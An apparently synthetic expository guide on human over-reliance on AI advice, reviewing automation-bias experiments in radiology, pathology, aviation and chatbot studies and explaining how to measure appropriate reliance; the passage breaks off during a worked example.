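# Limiting Over-Reliance on AI Advice: How to Design and Test Procedures for People Who Work with AI

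## What over-reliance is and why a human reviewer may not prevent it

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Policymakers and companies often respond to the risk of AI errors by keeping a person in charge of the final decision. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) calls these users "the last line of defense". Human review can fail even when the person knows the right answer. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025), three junior doctors read 1,672 sets of X-rays of injured children from a hospital in Leipzig. For each set, a doctor recorded any fractures and their locations, saw the boxes that a commercial program had drawn around suspected fractures, and then answered again. The program often mistook normal features of a growing skeleton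 for breaks. On the X-ray of an eight-year-old girl's foot, which had two real fractures, it marked three other places where nothing was broken. After seeing the program's results, doctors changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 1.5% of cases and a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 4.1%, so their accuracy improved overall.

Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting the AI's advice when it is right. It can be just as harmful. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of doctors examining the gullet for early cancer, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that this takes more than agreeing often with a good system. Someone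 who accepts everything from an accurate AI will score well without showing that they can tell when it is wrong.

Trust is distinct from reliance, which is behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or distrust it but have no alternative. Designers therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire to determine whether users will catch the AI's mistakes.

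Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other information, including evidence against it. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (a commission error), as when a doctor diagnoses a fracture because the program has marked a healthy growth plate. It can also lead them to not act because the automation gave no warning (an omission error), as when the doctor misses a real fracture that the program left unmarked. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

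### Origins in control rooms and cockpits

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account, and it deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industrial processes. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People do both of these tasks badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down a reading without taking it in.

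Taking over from the computer is no easier. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again when expertise is needed. Bainbridge also concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because a company installs the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are correct.

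Bainbridge argued from vigilance research and plant experience rather than a new experiment, and the argument applies most directly to someone waiting for a rare failure. The Leipzig doctors were better placed because they had to read every image anyway. A clerk who approves several hundred automated decisions a day is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

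In the best-known experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students used a flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press buttons whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it was not fully reliable and that the other instruments were always right.

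On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these and students without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On six more, the aid issued a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, also covers the 88 events on which the aid was right:

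| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gives no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained its users about eleven correct responses and lost them about six (a figure implied by the totals), so on balance it helped. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have been right to keep the aid, but it would not have seen that its staff were making mistakes they had almost never made before.

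A second experiment in Skitka's report tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student shared the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to do. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors. Telling participants that they must verify each directive made no detectable difference, and neither did printing "Verify" beside it. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

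Professional pilots can also rely too much on automated warnings. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they could have checked it against other indicators. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

These experiments are old, and their percentages should not be applied to present-day AI. The aids were simple alert systems with planted faults, and most participants were undergraduates. But the experiments showed that people make these errors even when they know the aid is fallible and have perfectly reliable instruments in front of them.

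### Why people accept wrong advice

The oldest explanation for over-reliance is that people save effort by accepting a recommendation instead of weighing the evidence themselves. The students in the simulator could have checked the gauges each time, but often they seem not to have bothered. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call this weak automation bias, in which the user follows the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence.

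They contrast it with strong automation bias, where the user knows about the contrary evidence but follows the system anyway, probably out of deference to a source that seems more expert. Their example is the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003, which shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The operators had accepted the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

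Which of the two explanations matters more seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to get. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in early work by Skitka's group, where all the data were easy to see, a belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted whether people followed wrong advice. When people had to look for the data, that belief mattered much less than attention and effort. A designer who puts the contrary evidence in the middle of the screen should therefore help users who would not have looked for it, but may not help those who assume that the computer knows better.

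Language models could make deference worse, because their fluent, assured prose can make an answer sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises this concern but found no study that tested it directly.

Another possible explanation is anchoring, the disproportionate influence of the first piece of information on later judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier ones, and its influence grew under time pressure. By the researchers' count, wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time.

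Moving towards the AI's advice may not itself be a fault. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. By that standard, the pathologists' averaging looks fairly sensible. The damage came from cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right.

People may also over-rely on an aid because they feel less responsible for the task. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task with others, and Skitka's group suggested that the same can happen when they share it with a computer. Consistent with this, participants who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this feeling after flying, so it may have been a result of relying on the aid rather than the reason for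 it.

The last proposed cause is the effort of checking. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, draw on earlier research to argue that the harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it too much. Competing work makes checking harder. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older experiments, found that experts and novices alike monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Designers can probably do more about the effort of checking than about the other causes. It is hard to make people less inclined to save effort, but much easier to give them quicker access to the evidence.

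### When accepting wrong advice is reasonable

Accepting wrong advice is not always a lapse. Suppose an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100, a person working alone is right in 85, and the person has no way to tell which five recommendations are wrong. The best policy is then to accept every recommendation. The person will over-rely five times, in the sense of accepting wrong advice, but more care would not have improved the result.

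Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one possible reason for it. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that the word "bias" fits only where the user had access to contrary evidence, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. A reviewer with ten seconds per case may be approving wrong outputs because of the schedule, in which case the remedy is to change the schedule.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates reliance, defined as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, from the person's difficulty in telling situations apart and forming accurate beliefs about them. It compares the person's performance with the payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker would expect from the same task. A person can fall short of this benchmark by following the AI too often overall, or by following it at a sensible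 rate but in the wrong cases.

The Leipzig study shows how hard the line is to draw in practice. When the doctors changed a diagnosis, their confidence in the first one had been low, around 1.4 to 2.1 on a four-point scale. Deferring to a program with 87% accuracy when unsure is reasonable, and it helped more often than it hurt. But the program had put a question mark on 90% of its false alarms, so the doctors often had a usable warning. The published figures do not include how many of their wrong changes followed a box with a question mark.

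Telling users to distrust the AI will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the example above, a person who rejected every recommendation would never accept a wrong one but would make three times as many mistakes. A procedure is useful when it helps people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

### First answer, advice, final answer

To find out whether people can tell the cases apart, researchers borrowed the judge-advisor system, a method from the study of advice between people. The judge (the human user) gives a first answer, the advisor (the AI) gives advice, and the judge then gives a final answer. The Leipzig doctors worked in this order, so Ziegner and colleagues could count the correct first answers the doctors changed to wrong ones.

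*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains how to judge reliance from three answers: the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer. If the user starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the user starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and refusing to switch is under-reliance. When the first answer and the advice agree, the comparison can't show whether the user relied on the AI, because the user might have reached the same conclusion without help. The experimental measure is therefore narrower than the everyday meaning of over-reliance, because it doesn't count a user who shares the AI's mistake from the start.

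Another limitation of the method is that it requires people to make a decision before they see the advice, which many workplaces do not. Its results may therefore poorly predict how people use a product that shows the AI's answer as soon as the case opens. *Who Goes First?* (2022) studied the effect of this order by comparing radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start with radiologists who saw it only after making a provisional decision.

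Order is one part of an interaction protocol, the rules for who does what, in what order, and what each side sees when a person and an AI share a task. Doctors at two hospitals with the same software may make different mistakes if the hospitals use different protocols. *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, a 2021 study of radiologists, found that teams with a good protocol could outperform both the people and the AI working separately.

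The designer of a protocol first measures how people rely on the AI in the task, then anticipates the AI's errors and divides the work accordingly. Next, the designer decides when the advice should appear, how to show people how much to trust it, and what evidence will let them check it. AI agents and long outputs need separate arrangements. The last steps are to train the users and test the whole protocol before release.

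## How often people accept wrong AI advice

In experiments published since 2023, the rate at which people accepted wrong AI advice ranged from about 7% to about 80%. The rates differ largely because researchers counted different things, though the difficulty of the task and the person's freedom to ignore the AI also matter. Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine.

### Doctors reading medical images

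Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, along with suggestions that the researchers had prepared but presented as coming from an AI system. For each mammogram, the radiologist chose a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

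| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The 45.5% figure is rough because the most experienced group had only five people. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow an AI suggestion that rated the breast as more suspicious than it was.

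These figures also count a radiologist as wrong if they rejected the suggestion and picked a different wrong category, so they don't measure exactly how often radiologists copied the AI. The study compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. It gave no figure for the same radiologists reading the same images unaided, so some of the errors might have happened anyway. But a drop of 60 points is probably too large to be explained by the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions being harder to read.

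Unlike *Automation bias in mammography*, a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. "Unremarkable" was the lowest point on a scale of suspicion, so part of the change may be slightly lower certainty rather than false diagnoses.

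An AI can do as much damage by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI. The readers made omission errors on a large scale, although the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI mistakes.

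The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues found a much lower rate, 7%. Their AI was a working program that made its own mistakes. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the threshold for a type of DNA test. Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 changed from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right after correct advice. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

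Some of those 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating cell percentages by eye is imprecise, so a person who says 28% one day may well say 23% two weeks later. The experts always had the AI on their second look at an image, and no group repeated the task without it, so the experiment could not measure how often estimates change anyway.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses and wrong labels

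Doctors can read an image in seconds. A written case takes longer, which gives them more time to notice that something doesn't fit, but they still miss errors. In 2025 researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

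The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that trained doctors who were free to ignore a chatbot's advice still did worse when it was wrong. Reasoning scores averaged about 85% in the group given unmodified advice and about 73% in the group whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases. Both averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about twice as large. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the AI training helped.

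In all these experiments, the doctor had to judge the advice from the case itself. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors a better way to judge it by showing them what happened to their patients. In two online experiments, they analysed the decisions of 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

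The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The drug's effectiveness, measured as the difference between those rates, was therefore 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 for both groups. Doctors still gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

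The treatment pattern helped hide the mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients had received the drug. A doctor who kept a rough mental tally of recoveries would think the label was correct. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare the two groups' recoveries separately among treated and untreated patients. But on average only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, which left little evidence for the second comparison.

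The second experiment partly removed that excuse. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to the AI, because the experiments had no group of doctors who saw the patients without labels, or with labels from a human colleague. People often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and an earlier version with members of the public, which did not present the labels as AI-based, gave similar results. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing else is known about the patient,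 though this reason is weaker by the sixtieth patient than for the first few. In practice, an organisation may expect its staff to discover a faulty system from experience, even though their reliance on the system affects that experience.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

The 80% figure comes from reasoning puzzles. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

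In the first experiment, 121 people answered questions alone, and 238 could use or ignore a chatbot shown beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% on those where it was set to give the wrong one.

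Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice only somewhat less often, 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The term may overstate what the 79.8% shows. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half the questions wrong, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot would probably have given the same answer without it. Others may have checked the explanation and found it convincing. A better measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy from 45.8% with no chatbot to 31.5% with wrong advice, or about 14 points. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the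 chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Most experiments don't let people decline to answer when they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) uses declining to answer as its main measure. In five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could leave any of them unanswered. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

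| Experiment | Money at stake | Questions left unanswered without AI | Questions left unanswered with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% |
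| 4: AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People answered more questions but got fewer right when the AI was available. When no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

The confidence ratings in the second experiment may be the most useful result for a designer. Without AI and without money at stake, people rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so the group's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. With the AI, their confidence rose to 76 while their accuracy dropped to 10%, and nearly everyone lost the doubt that might have prompted them to check the AI's advice.

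Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. People who have had many good answers from chatbots have some reason to expect a good answer about a film, and six questions without feedback gave them little chance to learn otherwise. The experiments show what happens when people trust an AI on a type of question it handles badly and nothing on the screen warns them. The researchers list as an open question whether people would be as unwilling to admit ignorance with an AI that was usually right.

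### Why the rates run from 7% to 80%

Much of the range comes from the choice of denominator. When people in Shaw and Nave's experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time. They consulted it on 52.8% of the questions where it was set to be wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such questions. The same behaviour can therefore be correctly reported as a rate of 80%, a rate of 42% or a loss of 14 points, depending on what is being measured.

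The 7% from Rosbach and colleagues has a far larger denominator because it is a share of all the estimates that the experts made with the AI. These include estimates for images on which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so wrong advice could not have overturned a right answer. If, for example, the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, the same 38 changes would be 27% of the cases with wrong advice, and an even higher share of those in which the expert had started out right.

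The numerators differ as well. The pathology study counted only people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The puzzle experiment counted everyone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer, including those who would have given it anyway. The mammography figures include all wrong ratings, whatever caused them.

People also accept more wrong advice when they know less about the question themselves. The film questions were nearly impossible to answer without help, and the puzzles were designed to mislead. The pathologists, by contrast, were doing a routine part of their job, and most had more than 15 years' experience. The form of the pathologists' answers may also have mattered. Someone estimating a percentage can move partway towards the AI's estimate and still end up on the right side of the threshold, while someone choosing between two diagnoses has to pick one.

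Whether people choose to consult the AI affects who is counted. People who open a chatbot are presumably unsure, so they will tend to accept what they find. But in the film experiments, the results were much the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically, which suggests that choice is not the whole explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that much AI advice now appears this way, in search summaries and writing tools.

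The share of planted errors varies widely between studies. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set of mammograms and half the cases for one group of Pakistani physicians, and nearly all its answers about films were wrong. A high share gives researchers enough errors to count, but it also makes the total harm look much worse than it would with a good system. In principle, it could also lower the rate at which people accept wrong advice, because people who see many mistakes have more chances to become suspicious. The mammogram readers had little reason for suspicion at the start, since the first ten suggestions they received were all correct.

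### Experience, time pressure and money

Experience usually reduces reliance on wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating despite a wrong suggestion, and the most experienced readers of brain scans seemed unaffected by false alarms. Rosbach and colleagues measured the pathologists' reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Reliance averaged about 0.5 and fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

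This evidence is weaker than it looks because the groups are small and researchers can't assign experience at random. Treating seniority as a safeguard would be unwise, since even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and the doctors in the drug experiments had practised for more than ten years on average. In the puzzles, where nobody had relevant professional experience, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow it.

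The pathologists made half their estimates against a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but in those cases the estimates made under time pressure were off by an average of about 28 percentage points, compared with 19 for the others. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes over-reliance more severe but not more frequent, though 19 cases in each condition provide only weak evidence. They also note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases, which may affect people differently from an on-screen countdown.

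In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested how time pressure affected people's accuracy on the puzzles. Correct answers from the chatbot made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. This suggests that an organisation that adopts AI to handle more cases may do well while the AI is right, and so have little warning of what happens when the AI is wrong.

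Paying people for right answers helps to a limited extent. In three of the film experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and received nothing for leaving a question blank. The sums were small, although six right answers would have earned more than the basic fee of £0.30. With these incentives, participants who could choose whether to ask the AI asked it less often (in the third experiment, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3). When the AI was available, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% in the second experiment, from 11% to 16% in the third and from 7% to 14% in the fourth. People without AI still did far better in all three experiments.

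Under the payment rule, answering pays off on average only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, people with money at stake and access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. Given that belief, they were right to answer, but they got 17% of the questions right. Incentives make people act more carefully on their beliefs, but can do little to correct a mistaken belief that the AI is reliable.

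In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. Shaw and Nave expected this to make people think harder and override the chatbot more often. The combination improved performance and may have weakened the tendency to follow wrong advice, but wrong advice still made people less accurate. Because payment and feedback were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

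### Evidence that experts resist the AI

In some studies, people often resisted the AI's advice or did not consult it. The pathologists crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, whether or not the AI was right. The people solving puzzles did not open the chatbot on almost half the questions. When it was set to be correct, people with access to it still got 29% of the answers wrong, counting both those who consulted it and those who did not.

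The largest study in a working hospital found no sign that doctors were copying the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, a chatbot interviewed two-thirds of the patients and wrote the specialist a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the rest, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex. Consultations were about 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot by themselves.

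The researchers checked whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes on patients who had used the chatbot from the notes on those who had not. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two sets of notes on five points, including diagnosis, tests and treatment. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the AI's content.

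It is good evidence against wholesale copying of text, but much weaker evidence about over-reliance. A doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis and write it up in the usual style, and a few such cases among hundreds of sound ones would barely change the overall pattern of the notes. The published results do not cover how the doctors responded to errors in the chatbot's reports. Where the doctors' notes could be compared with the reports, the two seldom disagreed, which could mean that the chatbot was good or that the doctors deferred to it. The doctors clearly thought the reports influenced them in some way, since 63 of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

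People may also hold AI and human colleagues to different standards. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026), a news article, describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed identical recommended grades for the same student work, but some believed the grades came from an AI and others believed they came from a human grader. When a recommended grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it by more if it was labelled as coming from an AI. The article reports that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, but does not make clear exactly what the gap measures.

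*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors behaved differently from the graders. The same incorrect advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The two results need not conflict. A grader who thinks a mark is too harsh already has an opinion and only needs the confidence to act on it, whereas a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis may accept help from any source that sounds competent. If so, hiding or changing the AI label would do little for the doctor. The grading result also suggests that a reviewer who often overrules the AI is not necessarily a good reviewer, because some of the corrections may be reactions to the label that have little to do with the work.

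### From the laboratory to ordinary work

An organisation cares about how many decisions go wrong because someone accepted bad advice. That number depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often people accept its errors. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and its users accept half of those errors, one decision in a hundred goes wrong because of over-reliance. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases and users still accept half of its errors, 15 in a hundred go wrong. The totals in some experiments are alarming in large part because the researchers planted so many mistakes.

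The acceptance rate could be higher or lower in everyday use than in experiments. Bainbridge warned that people who monitor machines find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. A radiologist who has seen a program get 500 cases right in a row could easily be less watchful than one who has seen ten. Real errors may also be more or less plausible than planted ones, depending on how the researchers wrote the planted ones. But doctors may accept fewer errors in practice, because they know more about the patient, can ask a colleague and may have to answer for the result. Carelessness can also harm a patient, which it could not do in the mammography experiment.

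Simulated systems create another difficulty, because people's reactions depend on what they believe about the AI. Vinas and colleagues did not tell their doctors whether anyone had tested the classification, and suspect most assumed someone had. They think doctors would have paid more attention to the recoveries if the label had described the system as experimental. Participants in most of these experiments were also new to the AI and used it for an hour or two at most. Regular users might learn where a system tends to fail, or might stop checking its advice, and one-off experiments cannot show which is more common.

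## Measuring reliance on a given task

Published rates of over-reliance vary too much for an organisation to assume that any of them applies to its own staff. Before changing a procedure, it should measure how the people who will use the AI rely on it in their own task. To do this, it needs a set of realistic cases with known correct answers and a record of what the person and the AI answered in each. The choice of measure matters as much as the data, because some common measures can improve while decisions get worse.

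### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

The easiest measure of reliance is how often the person's final answer matches the AI's. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and the reviewer agrees with it in 91 and overrules it in nine. The reviewer's final score is 89 if all nine overrides were right and 71 if all were wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives this range for any combination of AI accuracy and agreement. When an AI is right 70% of the time and a person agrees with it 70% of the time, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

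Another common measure is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It has the same weakness, because it rises whether people switch to right or wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that when people got no feedback on their answers, an assistant whose earlier advice had all been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one whose earlier advice had all been right. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported agreement and eight reported switching.

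Trust questionnaires record attitudes rather than behaviour, and are an even weaker guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily.

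*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a three-item trust scale that responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. A designer could use such a scale to check whether users have noticed that a system has got worse. According to the review, though, a high or low score can't by itself establish good judgement.

### Two rates that start from a first answer

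In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that many researchers now use. Both use the judge-advisor order and count only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that the person keeps after wrong advice.

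Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would resolve every disagreement with the AI correctly. Schemmer and colleagues insist on the first answer partly because they see a major ethical difference between AI advice that leads a competent person to make a mistake and advice that merely fails to correct someone who would have been wrong anyway.

Either rate is easy to misread on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time. When the advice came without explanations, people corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers after right advice and kept 71.9% of their right answers after wrong advice. They therefore switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%). The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise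 wrong advice, but the similarity of the switching rates suggests that people were mainly sticking to their first answers.

When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched in 38.9% of cases after right advice and 30.6% after wrong advice. The gap was wider than without the highlighting. Average trust hardly changed (4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it), so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the difference.

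A quick check is to add the two rates. They will total about 1 for someone who switches without regard to the quality of the advice, however often they switch. A total clearly above 1 suggests that the person can tell right advice from wrong to some degree.

### A worked example

In the example of the reviewer who agreed with the AI in 91 of 100 cases, the AI is right in 80. The reviewer's first answer is right in 60 of those 80 cases and in 10 of the other 20, for a total of 70. When the AI agrees with the first answer, the reviewer keeps it. When they disagree, the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where the AI is right and keeps the first answer in 4 of the 10 where the AI is wrong. The last column of the table shows the results under a changed procedure.

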